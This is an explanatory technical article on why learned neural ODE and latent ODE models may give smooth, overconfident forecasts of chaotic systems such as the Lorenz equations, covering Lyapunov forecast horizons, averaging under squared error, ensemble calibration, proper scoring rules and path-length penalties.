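# Smooth, overconfident forecasts of chaotic systems by learned ODE models, and how to test for chaos first

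## Learned ODE models, chaos and the origin of the warning

A learned ODE model is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network fitted to data. Scientists use such models to forecast systems whose governing equations they do not know, by fitting the network to past measurements and then solving the equation forward in time. This can give good forecasts beyond the last measurement for a swinging pendulum or a population of predators and prey. Chaotic systems are harder to forecast because a tiny error in the starting state grows exponentially. After a while nobody can predict the system's state, yet the solver still returns a definite curve for as long as it runs. The Princeton astrophysicists Sampson and Melchior (2024) warned in *Path-minimizing Latent ODEs for improved extrapolation and inference* that this curve might be smooth and overconfident while the real system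 behaves chaotically.

### From a differential equation to a learned one

An ordinary differential equation, or ODE, gives the rate of change of a system's state as a function of the state itself. If z stands for the state (a list of numbers such as positions, temperatures or head counts), the equation reads

dz/dt = f(z)

The starting state determines every later state. For most choices of f, nobody can write the solution as a formula, so a program called a solver approximates it in small steps. The simplest method, Euler's method, evaluates f at the current state, moves the state a short way in the direction f gives, and repeats. Modern solvers also estimate the error of each step and shorten the step when the error is too large. This keeps the computed curve close to the exact solution of the equation in the program, but it doesn't test whether that equation is the right one.

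Normally f comes from theory, but *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with a neural network. Training starts from arbitrary network weights, solves the equation forward, and compares the resulting curve with the measurements. Chen and colleagues then use the adjoint method to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the mismatch. This method solves a second ODE backwards in time, from the last measurement to the first, which avoids storing every step of the forward solution. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch, then repeats the cycle. A forecast continues the trained model's forward solution past the end of the data.

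Measurements are often noisy or irregular, or leave out variables that matter. A latent ODE model handles this by running the differential equation on hidden variables. In Chen and colleagues' version, an encoder (a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time) runs backwards through the observations and returns a probability distribution over the hidden starting state. The solver carries that state forward, and a decoder network turns each later hidden state into a prediction. They tested the model on 1,000 noisy two-dimensional spirals, half clockwise and half counter-clockwise. With 30 of the 100 points on each spiral to work from, its typical error on points beyond the training stretch was 0.16, against 0.39 for a plain recurrent network. *Latent Space Energy-Based Neural ODEs* (Cheng et al., 2025) presents a variant for long-horizon prediction of oscillating systems,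 videos and simulated bodies in motion.

One network f serves all the systems in such a training set, so the hidden starting state must encode both where the system is now and which system it is. That state determines the whole hidden trajectory, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, can be extended arbitrarily far forwards or backwards in time. The procedure doesn't indicate when the output stops matching the real system.

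### Chaos in three equations

Chaos is bounded, deterministic motion in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially on average. "Deterministic" means that there is no noise, so the same starting state always leads to the same future. "Bounded" rules out cases like two savings accounts earning compound interest, whose balances grow apart exponentially but are easy to predict. The definition in the University of Warwick course notes *Chaos in continuous-time dynamical systems* also requires that some trajectories never settle to a fixed point or a repeating cycle.

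The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the phenomenon by accident. According to *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), he restarted a twelve-variable weather simulation from a printout rounded to three decimals. The new run followed the old one at first, but the differences doubled roughly every four simulated days, and sometime in the second month the two runs stopped resembling each other.

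Looking for a simpler case, Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, arrived at three equations for a layer of fluid warmed from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = ρx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − βz

x is the strength of the rolling motion, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz used σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, which are the usual settings.

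Lorenz started the system close to rest and advanced it in steps of 0.01 time units. After an early surge, y oscillated regularly, with each swing slightly larger than the last, until about step 1,650 (time 16.5). It then changed sign at irregular intervals, making one or more swings on one side of zero before crossing to the other. A record that stopped at time 16 would have shown a slowly growing oscillation and no sign of this irregular behavior.

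An attractor is the set of states to which trajectories settle. It can be a point, a closed loop or, as in the Lorenz system, a chaotic set. The Lorenz attractor has two lobes, each winding around an unstable state of steady convection, and one circuit takes about 0.7 time units. During a circuit, any small blob of starting states shrinks to 0.00007 of its original volume. This contraction is compatible with chaos because the blob flattens, stretching in one direction while it collapses in another. Because the motion is bounded, the stretched sheet has to fold back over itself.

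The same equations behave quite differently as ρ changes. Below 1, all motion dies out. At 21, the system can move irregularly for a while before settling into steady convection, which becomes unstable only above 24.74. At 350, one of the values plotted in the University of Warwick notes, the motion is a regular loop. A range of states or parameter values with one kind of long-run behaviour is called a regime, and these equations have several.

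### The forecast horizon

The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If Δ(t) is the distance between two trajectories at time t, *Introduction to chaos and diffusion* defines it as

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (Δ(0) → 0) (1/t) ln [Δ(t) / Δ(0)]

The limit of zero initial gap has to be taken before the limit of infinite time, because two trajectories on a bounded attractor cannot get farther apart than the attractor's width, so any finite gap eventually stops growing. A positive λ in bounded motion means chaos. For the Lorenz system, λ is about 0.9. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (Schötz and Boers, 2025) uses 0.906. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. For the Lorenz system it is 1.1 time units, or roughly one and a half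 circuits of a lobe.

From this one can work out how long a forecast lasts. An initial error δ grows on average as

error(t) = δ · exp(λt)

The forecast fails when the error reaches a size a that the user cannot tolerate. Setting δ · exp(λT) = a, dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(a / δ)

This example uses an error tolerance of 10 in the Lorenz system. The centres of the two lobes are 24 apart, so with an error of 10 we barely know which lobe the system is on. With λ = 0.9, the horizons are as follows.

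| Initial error | Horizon (time units) | Horizon (Lyapunov times) | Circuits of a lobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.6 | about 7 |
| 0.001 | 10.2 | 9.2 | about 15 |
| 0.000001 | 17.9 | 16.1 | about 26 |
| 0.000000001 | 25.6 | 23.0 | about 37 |

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately, reducing the error from 0.001 to 0.000001, extends the forecast by 7.7 time units. The next thousandfold improvement adds another 7.7. Accepting a worse forecast does not help much either, because the tolerance is inside the same logarithm. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* adds the condition that the tolerance must not be too large, because exponential growth stops once the error is comparable to the size of the attractor.

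Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, cite a convention that meaningful predictions end after two or three Lyapunov times. By the formula, this assumes a tolerance only 7 to 20 times the initial error. That may be fair for field measurements, but it is far too pessimistic for clean simulated data, as Schötz and Boers demonstrated. They fitted high-degree polynomials that map the state at one moment to the state a short step later (so not a learned ODE model), and their forecasts stayed within half a standard deviation of the true Lorenz trajectory for 36 Lyapunov times. The relative error early in those forecasts was between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, for which the formula gives 34 to 36. With training data at much higher numerical precision, they reached 105 Lyapunov times. Long forecasts of chaotic systems are therefore possible, but they require extreme precision,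 and nobody can measure a system's state to sixteen digits outside a simulation.

The formula counts only the error in the starting state. A learned model's f is also imperfect and adds new error throughout the forecast, so T is closer to an upper bound than an estimate. The rate λ may also not be right for every size of error. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) considers systems in which smaller errors grow faster. If the growth rate rises steeply enough as the error shrinks, the horizon stays finite however accurately the starting state is measured.

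### What remains predictable after the horizon

Past the horizon, a forecaster can still hope to get the long-run statistics right, meaning averages and distributions over a very long trajectory. Lorenz noted in 1963 that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even though its details are not. For example, his own equations stay the same when x and y both change sign, so over a long run the system spends half its time on each lobe.

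A computed trajectory of a chaotic system can be useful even when it is wrong in detail. Rounding errors soon drive it away from the exact trajectory with the same start, but Motter and Campbell describe a property called shadowing, by which an exact trajectory from a slightly different starting state stays close to the computed one for a given stretch of time. According to the Stochastic Lifestyle blog post *How chaotic is chaos?*, the solver returns a trajectory on the attractor, but not the right one. For a learned model, this holds only if training has reproduced the attractor, and a low error on short forecasts does not guarantee that.

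### Later times and unfamiliar systems

"Extrapolation" can mean forecasting past the end of the training period, or forecasting out-of-distribution, that is, outside the range of starting states, parameters or regimes in the training data. The difference matters for chaos. Suppose a forecaster trains a model on a Lorenz trajectory at ρ = 28 from time 0 to time 100 and wants a forecast for times 100 to 120. The trajectory stays on an attractor that the data already cover, and the equations do not change with time, but even a forecast with a perfect f would stop tracking the true trajectory at the horizon. Now suppose that all the training records come from values of ρ at which the fluid settles to steady convection, and the forecaster wants a forecast at ρ = 28. This forecast is out-of-distribution, so f itself may be wrong from the first step, and the data contain no sustained chaos from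 which to learn it.

Sampson and Melchior tested both kinds of extrapolation on systems including predator and prey populations. In one test, they trained on records ending between times 25 and 30 and forecast to time 50. In another, they moved all four parameters 25% outside the training ranges. But the predator and prey populations in their equations follow a repeating cycle. A small error in the timing of a cycle grows roughly in proportion to elapsed time, not exponentially, so a good forecast at time 50 is weak evidence of how well the same model would forecast a chaotic system.

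### Where the warning comes from

The original warning is a three-sentence paragraph in the limitations section of that paper, which Sampson and Melchior posted in October 2024. The paper is about a training penalty that keeps the hidden trajectories of a latent ODE model short. They report good results on coupled and non-periodic systems and on out-of-distribution cases, but add that what makes the model good at these tasks could also make it return "overconfident, temporally smooth predictions" when the real system is chaotic. They expect trouble both in filling gaps between observations and in forecasting, and advise users to "screen for and avoid systems in chaotic states".

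The long paper presents this limitation as an expectation. Its experiments covered only a damped oscillator, a self-gravitating fluid and the predator–prey equations, none of which is chaotic. It also doesn't name a method of screening for chaos. The intended scope is not quite clear, because the long paper extends the limitation to "ODE models in general", while a shorter workshop version, *Path-minimizing Latent ODEs as Inference Models* (2024), refers to "latent ODE models in general".

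The warning is a plausible conjecture from people who know the method well, but it lacks most of the details needed to use it. It is unclear what would count as too smooth, since the Lorenz system's own curves are smooth. A latent ODE model can attach error bars to its forecast, but it is also unclear whether they widen at the rate set by λ. If smooth, overconfident forecasts of chaotic systems do occur, the cause could be the penalty on path length, something in the way any learned ODE model fits chaotic data, or training records that contain no chaos. A user who wants to follow the advice also needs a test for chaos that works on the available data, and some idea of how often that test is wrong.

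## What smooth and overconfident mean when the system is chaotic

Sampson and Melchior warned of "smooth" and "overconfident" forecasts but defined neither word. "Smooth" could mean that the forecast curve has no jumps in time, that it barely changes when the starting state changes, that it settles into regular motion, or that it averages over many possible futures. The first is harmless, but the other three are errors when the system is chaotic, and a user has to check for each one differently.

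### Four meanings of smooth

The solution of an ODE cannot jump, because its slope is finite at every moment. Even in the chaotic Lorenz system, the x variable moves continuously from one lobe to the other, though nobody can predict far in advance when it will cross. So an unbroken curve from a learned ODE model is not evidence that the model has missed chaos.

A learned model fails when its forecasts depend too weakly on the starting state, and a single forecast cannot reveal this. In the Lorenz system, with a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.9, a gap of 0.001 between two starting states grows on average to 0.09 over 5 time units. In a learned model with an exponent of 0.3, the same gap would reach only 0.0045. A single trajectory from either system might look like a plausible Lorenz trajectory. But a forecaster who ran the learned model from several slightly different starting states would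 see the forecasts stay close together and wrongly conclude that they were reliable.

Regular long-run motion means that the model ends at a fixed point or in a repeating cycle, although the real system never repeats. In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) gave a stretch of Lorenz data to Chronos, a forecasting model pretrained on a large collection of time series, and had it continue the data. The largest Lyapunov exponent of the continuation was about 0.02, against 0.87 for the real system. Chronos was repeating a pattern from the data it had just received, at full size. For their own model, DynaMix, the exponent was 0.96. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that every other pretrained forecaster they tested ended in a fixed point or a cycle. None of these is a learned ODE model, so the results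 don't show how often learned ODE models fail this way. For a learned ODE model fitted to Lorenz data, *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) reports small test errors but wrong long-run statistics, which is a related problem but not necessarily regular motion.

A forecast that settles toward the average looks different from one that repeats a cycle because its swings shrink. In tests on the x variable of the Lorenz system, *Context parroting* (2025) found that several pretrained forecasters underestimated the oscillations, in some cases by quickly moving to the mean. *Panda* (2025) reports that most forecasters built on transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) and trained on short-term error eventually move to the mean, including the Panda model itself.

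The average of a system's possible states may not be a possible state itself. In the Lorenz system, the long-run averages of x and y are both zero by symmetry. But once the system has settled into its chaotic motion, x and y are never both exactly zero, because the equations would then keep them at zero while z decayed, and the motion would end.

These failures overlap. A model whose forecasts always fade to the same constant is averaging, and its long-run forecasts are regular and no longer depend on where they started. But a model that repeats a full-sized cycle is regular without averaging, so checking the size of the swings would not reveal the problem.

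### An averaged forecast, step by step

The doubling map is a chaotic system simple enough to show where an averaged forecast comes from. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The gap between two nearby values doubles at every step, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

Suppose that a forecaster observes the signal cos(2πx), which swings between −1 and 1. The forecaster knows the starting value only to within an interval of width 0.01 centred on c, and every value in the interval is equally likely. Squared error is the usual measure of a forecast's quality. If the possible outcomes have mean m, the expected squared error of any forecast g is

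(g − m)² + variance of the outcomes

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best choice is g = m. After n steps, the signal from a start x is cos(2π 2ⁿ x). (Dropping whole numbers makes no difference to a cosine.) Its average over the interval is

m = (1/0.01) ∫ cos(2π 2ⁿ x) dx, from c − 0.005 to c + 0.005

= cos(2π 2ⁿ c) · sin(π 2ⁿ 0.01) / (π 2ⁿ 0.01)

The first factor is the full-size signal that would follow from the midpoint c, and the second shrinks it. The table compares this averaged forecast with one made by running the exact doubling rule from the midpoint. Both columns of errors are averages over all possible midpoints.

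| Step | Width of the stretched interval | Shrinking factor | Squared error, averaged forecast | Squared error, exact rule from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 1.28 | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10.24 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

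The true signal keeps its full amplitude throughout. The averaged forecast's amplitude holds for about five steps and then collapses, because by step 7 the possible states cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The minus sign at step 7 means the average has the opposite sign from the midpoint's signal.

A flat line at zero has a squared error of 0.50 at every step, and from step 6 onwards the exact rule does worse than that. Past the horizon, its forecast and the truth behave like two unrelated draws from the same distribution, so its squared error averages 1, the sum of their variances of 0.5 each. The same happens in the Lorenz system, where *Variability of echo state network prediction horizon for partially observed dynamical systems* (2023) followed a trained network's forecast for 200 Lyapunov times and found that the squared error levelled off near twice the variance of the attractor.

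This makes squared error a poor measure of long forecasts. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, reject it as a test of whether a model has recovered a chaotic system, partly because even a perfect reconstruction soon accumulates large errors. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes a related effect in weather forecasting, the "double penalty problem", in which a sharp feature in slightly the wrong place produces a larger error than a blurred one. A low squared error far past the horizon is a bad sign, because a forecast that carries no information about the truth can only get well below twice the variance by shrinking its swings.

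### Why averaging removes chaos from a model

If a deterministic model has learned to return the averaged forecast, its forecasts from two different starting states both fade to zero and therefore approach each other, while the true signals stay as far apart as ever. If the full state can be recovered from the model's output, the model's states must also converge, which is contraction, the opposite of chaos. A latent ODE model can be an exception, because its hidden state could keep moving chaotically while another hidden variable made the decoder fade the output. The forecast would still lose its dependence on the starting state.

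A learned ODE model also uses the same f at every moment, so unless it tracks elapsed time, it cannot follow the exact dynamics for five steps and start averaging at the sixth. Training that rewards averaging at late times therefore tends to alter the early part of the forecast too.

In *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, Brolly (2026) proved a general version of this. The proof splits the expected squared error at a given lead time into the gap between the model's average forecast and the true average, the spread of the model's forecasts, and a constant that training cannot affect. Spread therefore always adds to the error. As the lead time grows, the true average approaches the long-run mean, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error approaches that mean and has no spread.

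He tested the idea on a simulated two-layer fluid, an idealised atmosphere or ocean, using a neural network to correct a coarse simulation for the small-scale flow it leaves out. A deterministic correction worked best when he trained it on 24-day windows. Longer windows made the flow too smooth, and even the best version lost energy at scales below about 25 km. He then gave the same network a random input and trained it with a score for probability forecasts, and the error in the energy spectrum fell from 0.056 to 0.0037. *GraphCast* (2022) had already described a similar effect in a weather model, where longer training windows taught the model to blur its forecasts.

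Brolly's theorem applies to a learned ODE model only if the visible state leaves the future uncertain, as it does when a coarse simulation omits small eddies. If the data fix the starting state exactly, only one future is possible, and the average is the true trajectory. If measurements are noisy or incomplete, training again rewards the model for averaging, but the reward is strong only when the training windows extend past the forecast horizon. With much shorter windows, there is little reason to expect averaging from this cause.

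### Three forms of overconfidence

A forecast is overconfident if its stated uncertainty is too small for its errors. A learned ODE model's forecast can be overconfident because it includes no uncertainty estimate, because its spread is too small, or because its spread is right on average but too small when it matters.

A plain learned ODE model gives no estimate of uncertainty, because its solver returns a single curve. Anyone who acts on that curve without adding an error estimate is treating the uncertainty as zero. The overconfidence seems to lie in this use of the curve, since the curve itself includes no claim about its accuracy.

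An ensemble does give a spread, and there is a standard check on whether it is wide enough. If the truth behaves like one more member of an ensemble of n forecasts, Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give the relation

expected squared error of the ensemble mean = ((n + 1)/n) × expected ensemble variance

The factor (n + 1)/n accounts for the slight uncertainty in the mean of a small ensemble. With ten members and an average variance of 4, the squared error should be about 4.4. If it is 40, the ensemble is badly overconfident, provided the forecasts aren't biased in one direction, which also inflates the error.

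An unreliable ensemble can pass this check. Dirkson and Buehner show that the two sides can match even when the individual members vary too much or too little over the long run. A learned model whose attractor is the wrong size could therefore pass.

A match between the spread and the forecast error over all days can also hide errors in the spread that cancel over time. Suppose the typical forecast error is 1 on nine days out of ten and 5 on the tenth, when the system is in an unstable part of its attractor. A constant spread of 1.84 matches the root-mean-square error over all days, but on the unstable days the error is 2.7 times the spread. Chaotic systems are prone to this because nearby trajectories separate faster in some places than in others. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures the rate of separation over a limited stretch of a trajectory.

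Operational weather forecasts had this problem in 2018. *Flow-Dependent Reliability* (Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2018) reports that spread and error largely matched on average at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The team then picked out 54 cases with a similar starting pattern over North America, in which large storm systems may or may not develop and disturb the jet stream. *How can we make ensemble forecasts more skilful?* (Rodwell, 2018) reports that the model appeared to greatly underestimate the uncertainty in the jet stream in this situation, which the average over all situations had concealed.

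### Scoring a forecast with its uncertainty

Squared error rewards forecasts that leave out their uncertainty. A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) covers the two that matter most here, and lower scores are better for both.

The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome y. For a bell-shaped forecast with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is

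NLL = ln s + (y − μ)² / (2s²) + constant

The first term increases with the stated width s, and the second increases with the size of the error relative to s. If the error is 3, the two terms add up to 4.5 for s = 1, to 1.6 for s = 3 and to 2.3 for s = 10. Understating the uncertainty raises the total far more here than overstating it, and the total grows without limit as s goes to zero.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is gentler. It measures the area between two curves, after squaring the gap between them. One curve is the forecast's cumulative probability, and the other is a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, an equivalent formula is

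CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

CRPS measures a forecast's distance from the outcome and subtracts part of the forecast's spread. A single curve has no spread, so its CRPS is just its absolute error, as *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) notes.

In the doubling-map example, long past the horizon, a flat line at zero has an expected CRPS of 0.64, a single run of the exact rule has 0.81, and a large ensemble of such runs, started from points across the interval, has 0.41. Under squared error, the flat line scored better than the correct dynamics. Under CRPS, where lower is better, the correct dynamics beat the flat line only when they are run as an ensemble.

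An average of either score can hide overconfidence during unstable episodes. In the ten-day example above, narrowing the spread to 1 on the calm days and widening it to 5 on the unstable ones would improve the average NLL from 1.11 to 0.66 (leaving out the constant), so the score rewards better uncertainty. But someone who has only the first forecast sees 1.11 and cannot tell what is wrong with it. The difference in score may also be small. In *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling*, Herz, Pals and colleagues (2026) use the term "blind uncertainty" for error bars that ignore where the system is unstable. They compared two models of a noisy 20-variable chaotic system. Uncertainty grew by the same amount at every step in the first model, and according to the model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the state changes the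 next state, in the second. The correlation between predicted and true growth of uncertainty was 0 for the first model and 0.53 for the second, yet their average CRPS differed by only about 3%. It therefore seems safer to score calm and unstable stretches separately. Training can also make error bars too small. For example, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that applying squared error to random draws from the forecast pushes the stated spread towards zero.

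### Ignorance or randomness

Machine-learning researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process. A deterministic system has no randomness, so all uncertainty about it seems epistemic.

Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, argue that whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on how the forecaster sets up the problem. If a pendulum has one definite starting angle and a poor sensor measures it, the uncertainty is epistemic, because a better sensor would reduce it. If a person releases the pendulum slightly differently each time and the forecaster wants to describe all such releases, the starting angle is a random draw and the uncertainty is aleatoric. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026)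 makes the same point about a die, whose roll is random only for a model that leaves out the microscopic details. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends the more radical view that a probability always expresses somebody's degree of belief, whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance.

The doubling map shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Each step deletes the first digit after the point in the binary expansion of x. Measuring the starting value to within 0.01 gives between six and seven binary digits, and after seven steps they are all gone. The digits that determine the signal from then on were fixed from the start, but the forecaster does not know them. For a typical starting value, they are statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, and forecasting each further step requires measuring one more digit. The uncertainty is therefore epistemic in origin, but removing it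 past the horizon would require impractically precise measurement.

When the dynamics are noisy, even a perfect measurement of the starting state would not make long forecasts reliable. Durstewitz and colleagues ran the Lorenz system three times from an identical start. The runs soon separated with 1% noise, and with 10% noise, the researchers judged prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless.

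The classification affects what a forecaster should do, because a better sensor reduces uncertainty about the starting state, while more training data reduces uncertainty about f. Uncertainty about f can involve the type of behavior as well as the size of the error. Sale and colleagues point out that near the boundary between two regimes, a forecaster may not know whether the system will settle, cycle or behave chaotically. Someone who knows only that ρ in the Lorenz system lies between 20 and 28 is in this position.

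Bayesian versions of learned ODE models keep a probability distribution over the network's weights, which represents uncertainty about f. Stochastic versions add noise at every moment to represent randomness in the process. Neither automatically includes the error in the measured starting state, which is often the largest source of uncertainty early in a forecast. To include it, the forecaster has to carry a distribution of starting states through the learned equation. Even then, the error bars will widen at the right rate only if the learned f separates nearby states as fast as the real system does.

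## How penalties for short latent paths could hide chaos

Sampson and Melchior train their latent ODE model with a penalty that keeps its hidden variables nearly still. A model whose hidden state barely moves might separate nearby states too slowly for chaos and so produce a regular forecast. This is probably the reasoning behind their warning, though they don't spell it out. The reasoning is incomplete, because a hidden trajectory can be very short and still be chaotic. Nobody seems to have tested whether training would ever find such a trajectory.

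### The path-length penalty

The usual training of a latent ODE model penalises a distribution over hidden starting states that strays far from a bell curve. Sampson and Melchior remove both this distribution and the penalty on it. Their encoder returns a single hidden starting state, and training minimises

loss = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + w · S

The first term is the squared mismatch between the observations xᵢ and the model's reconstructions x̂ᵢ. S is the length of the hidden trajectory, and w is the weight of the penalty. To calculate S, they mark points z₁, z₂, … along the hidden trajectory and add up the distances between neighbours:

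S = Σ √[ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) ]

C is a diagonal matrix that measures the spread of each hidden variable across a batch of trajectories from different systems. With C, only motion relative to this spread counts, so training can't make S zero by encoding everything as the same point. If a hidden variable has a standard deviation of 2 across the batch and moves by 0.1 in one step, the penalty for that step is 0.1/2 = 0.05. If the encoder places the systems ten times farther apart and the step stays the same, the penalty falls to 0.005.

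(This calculation assumes that C contains variances, as in the usual Mahalanobis distance, which is the name the paper gives to the formula. But the paper also describes the entries as standard deviations. In that case, shrinking all the hidden variables a hundredfold would still reduce S tenfold, and C would protect less well against collapse.)

Training can therefore reduce S by slowing the motion within each trajectory or by moving the trajectories of different systems apart. Both changes make the hidden state depend mostly on which system it describes and only slightly on time. For predator and prey populations, the penalty made hidden trajectories about 30 times shorter on average. The decoder then has to turn small hidden movements into full-sized population cycles.

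A nearly constant hidden state helps in estimating a system's parameters. Sampson and Melchior trained a second network to estimate the predator–prey parameters and starting populations from the hidden state. With five observations, the relative squared error was 0.320, compared with 1.879 for the standard model. In the workshop version, they describe the standard model's estimates of the starting populations as biased and overconfident in this case. So on a regular system, the penalty seems to have reduced one kind of overconfidence. But removing the distribution over starting states also removed the model's own source of error bars for its forecasts.

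### Results on three regular systems

The test systems were a damped oscillator, the Lane–Emden equation and the predator–prey equations. The Lane–Emden equation describes how density falls with radius in a ball of gas held together by its own gravity. None of the three could be chaotic. The oscillator and the predator–prey equations, for example, have too few variables. The table gives mean squared errors for models that all use an ODE-RNN encoder, which combines a recurrent network with a learned ODE. In each pair of rows, the second gives errors beyond the training range.

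| System | Time or radius | Standard model | Path-length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillator | 20 | 24.59 | 0.328 |
| Damped oscillator | 90 | 730.8 | 0.767 |
| Lane–Emden | 7 | 0.064 | 0.0011 |
| Lane–Emden | 10 | 0.118 | 0.004 |
| Predator–prey | 25 | 13.96 | 5.19 |
| Predator–prey | 50 | 27.87 | 12.507 |

The improvement on the oscillator is very large, but it is hard to tell how good an error of 0.767 is. With the constants printed in the paper (mass 1, damping 1, spring constant 0.12), the motion would die away without oscillating. The paper classes the system as periodic, so one of the constants is probably a misprint.

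On the predator–prey system, the gain depends on the encoder. With a gated recurrent encoder, the error at time 50 fell only from 17.49 to 13.06. (The workshop version has 113.06 instead of 13.06, which looks like another misprint.) A rival method called HBNODE had the lowest error at time 25 (2.851), but its error reached 440.6 at time 50. Sampson and Melchior gave the standard model up to ten times as much training as their own. They kept the encoders two or three times smaller than in comparable studies, and they acknowledge that a larger network might have helped the standard model.

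With predator–prey parameters 25% outside the training ranges, the standard model's forecasts became almost straight lines soon after the observations ended. Forecasts from the model with a path-length penalty continued to cycle, as the populations should. The flat forecasts came from unfamiliar parameters in a model without the penalty, so a flat forecast is not a sign that the real system is chaotic.

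This may explain why Sampson and Melchior write that the "same strengths" could mislead. A biologist who sees predator numbers turn into a straight line knows something has gone wrong. A model that keeps producing neat cycles outside its training range is right about predators and prey, but on a chaotic system those cycles would be wrong and still look believable.

### Speed and separation

The penalty favours slow, regular hidden trajectories, but a chaotic forecast needs ones that separate exponentially. If both premises hold, training on chaotic data would tend to produce a regular model.

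The first premise is only partly right. Apart from the scaling by C, S is the average speed of the hidden state multiplied by the duration, so the penalty favours slow motion. But the penalty is the same for a tangled path as for a straight one of the same length, and Sampson and Melchior stress that they place no constraint on shape or curvature. The penalty can also make the motion regular only if the speed of the hidden state is linked to how fast neighbouring states separate.

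There is a limit on separation, but it doesn't involve speed. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for any two states z and z′,

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L |z − z′|

The gap between two hidden trajectories changes at the rate f(z) − f(z′). Its length Δ therefore grows at a rate of at most LΔ, and Grönwall's inequality turns this into

Δ(t) ≤ Δ(0) · exp(Lt)

Together with the definition of the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, this implies that λ ≤ L. For example, a learned f with L = 0.3 cannot have the Lorenz system's exponent of 0.9, whatever data it was trained on.

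A large L permits chaos but doesn't imply it. The bound is also very loose. For a differentiable f, the smallest valid L is the largest norm of the Jacobian at any state, where the norm is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. In the Lorenz system this norm is about 30 at the origin, so L must be more than thirty times λ.

Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, prove a related bound for a learned equation whose f is wrong by at most ε everywhere. If the true and learned trajectories start from the same state, then

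distance at time t ≤ (ε/L) · (exp(Lt) − 1)

where L is the constant of the learned f. With ε = 0.001 and L = 30, the permitted distance after one time unit is over 300 million, which is useless as an estimate of the error. But the formula does show why modellers like to keep L small: a small L limits how fast mistakes in f can accumulate.

The path-length penalty limits the size of f along the training trajectories, while L depends on how steeply f changes from one state to another. A small f can still change steeply. For example, f(z) = 0.001 · sin(1000z) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. *How to Train Your Neural ODE* (Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) also notes that, with a similar penalty, the Jacobian can be large even when training keeps f small.

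### A slow hidden trajectory that is chaotic

A rescaled Lorenz system shows that short paths and chaos are compatible. Let v be the Lorenz state, with dv/dt = F(v), and let the hidden state be u = v/1000. Then

du/dt = F(1000u) / 1000

The hidden state moves a thousand times more slowly than v, so its path is a thousand times shorter. Differentiating the right-hand side produces a factor of 1000, which cancels the division by 1000. The Jacobian is therefore unchanged, and so is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A decoder that multiplies by 1000 recovers the original motion exactly.

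Because of the scaling by C, S stays the same if a hidden variable contains only the shrunken motion, since its spread shrinks by the same factor. The encoder can avoid this by adding a label, a constant that differs between training trajectories, to each of the three moving variables and storing a copy in a fourth. The learned f and the decoder both subtract the copy to recover the motion. The spread of every hidden variable now comes almost entirely from the labels, so shrinking the motion reduces S, while the exponent remains 0.9.

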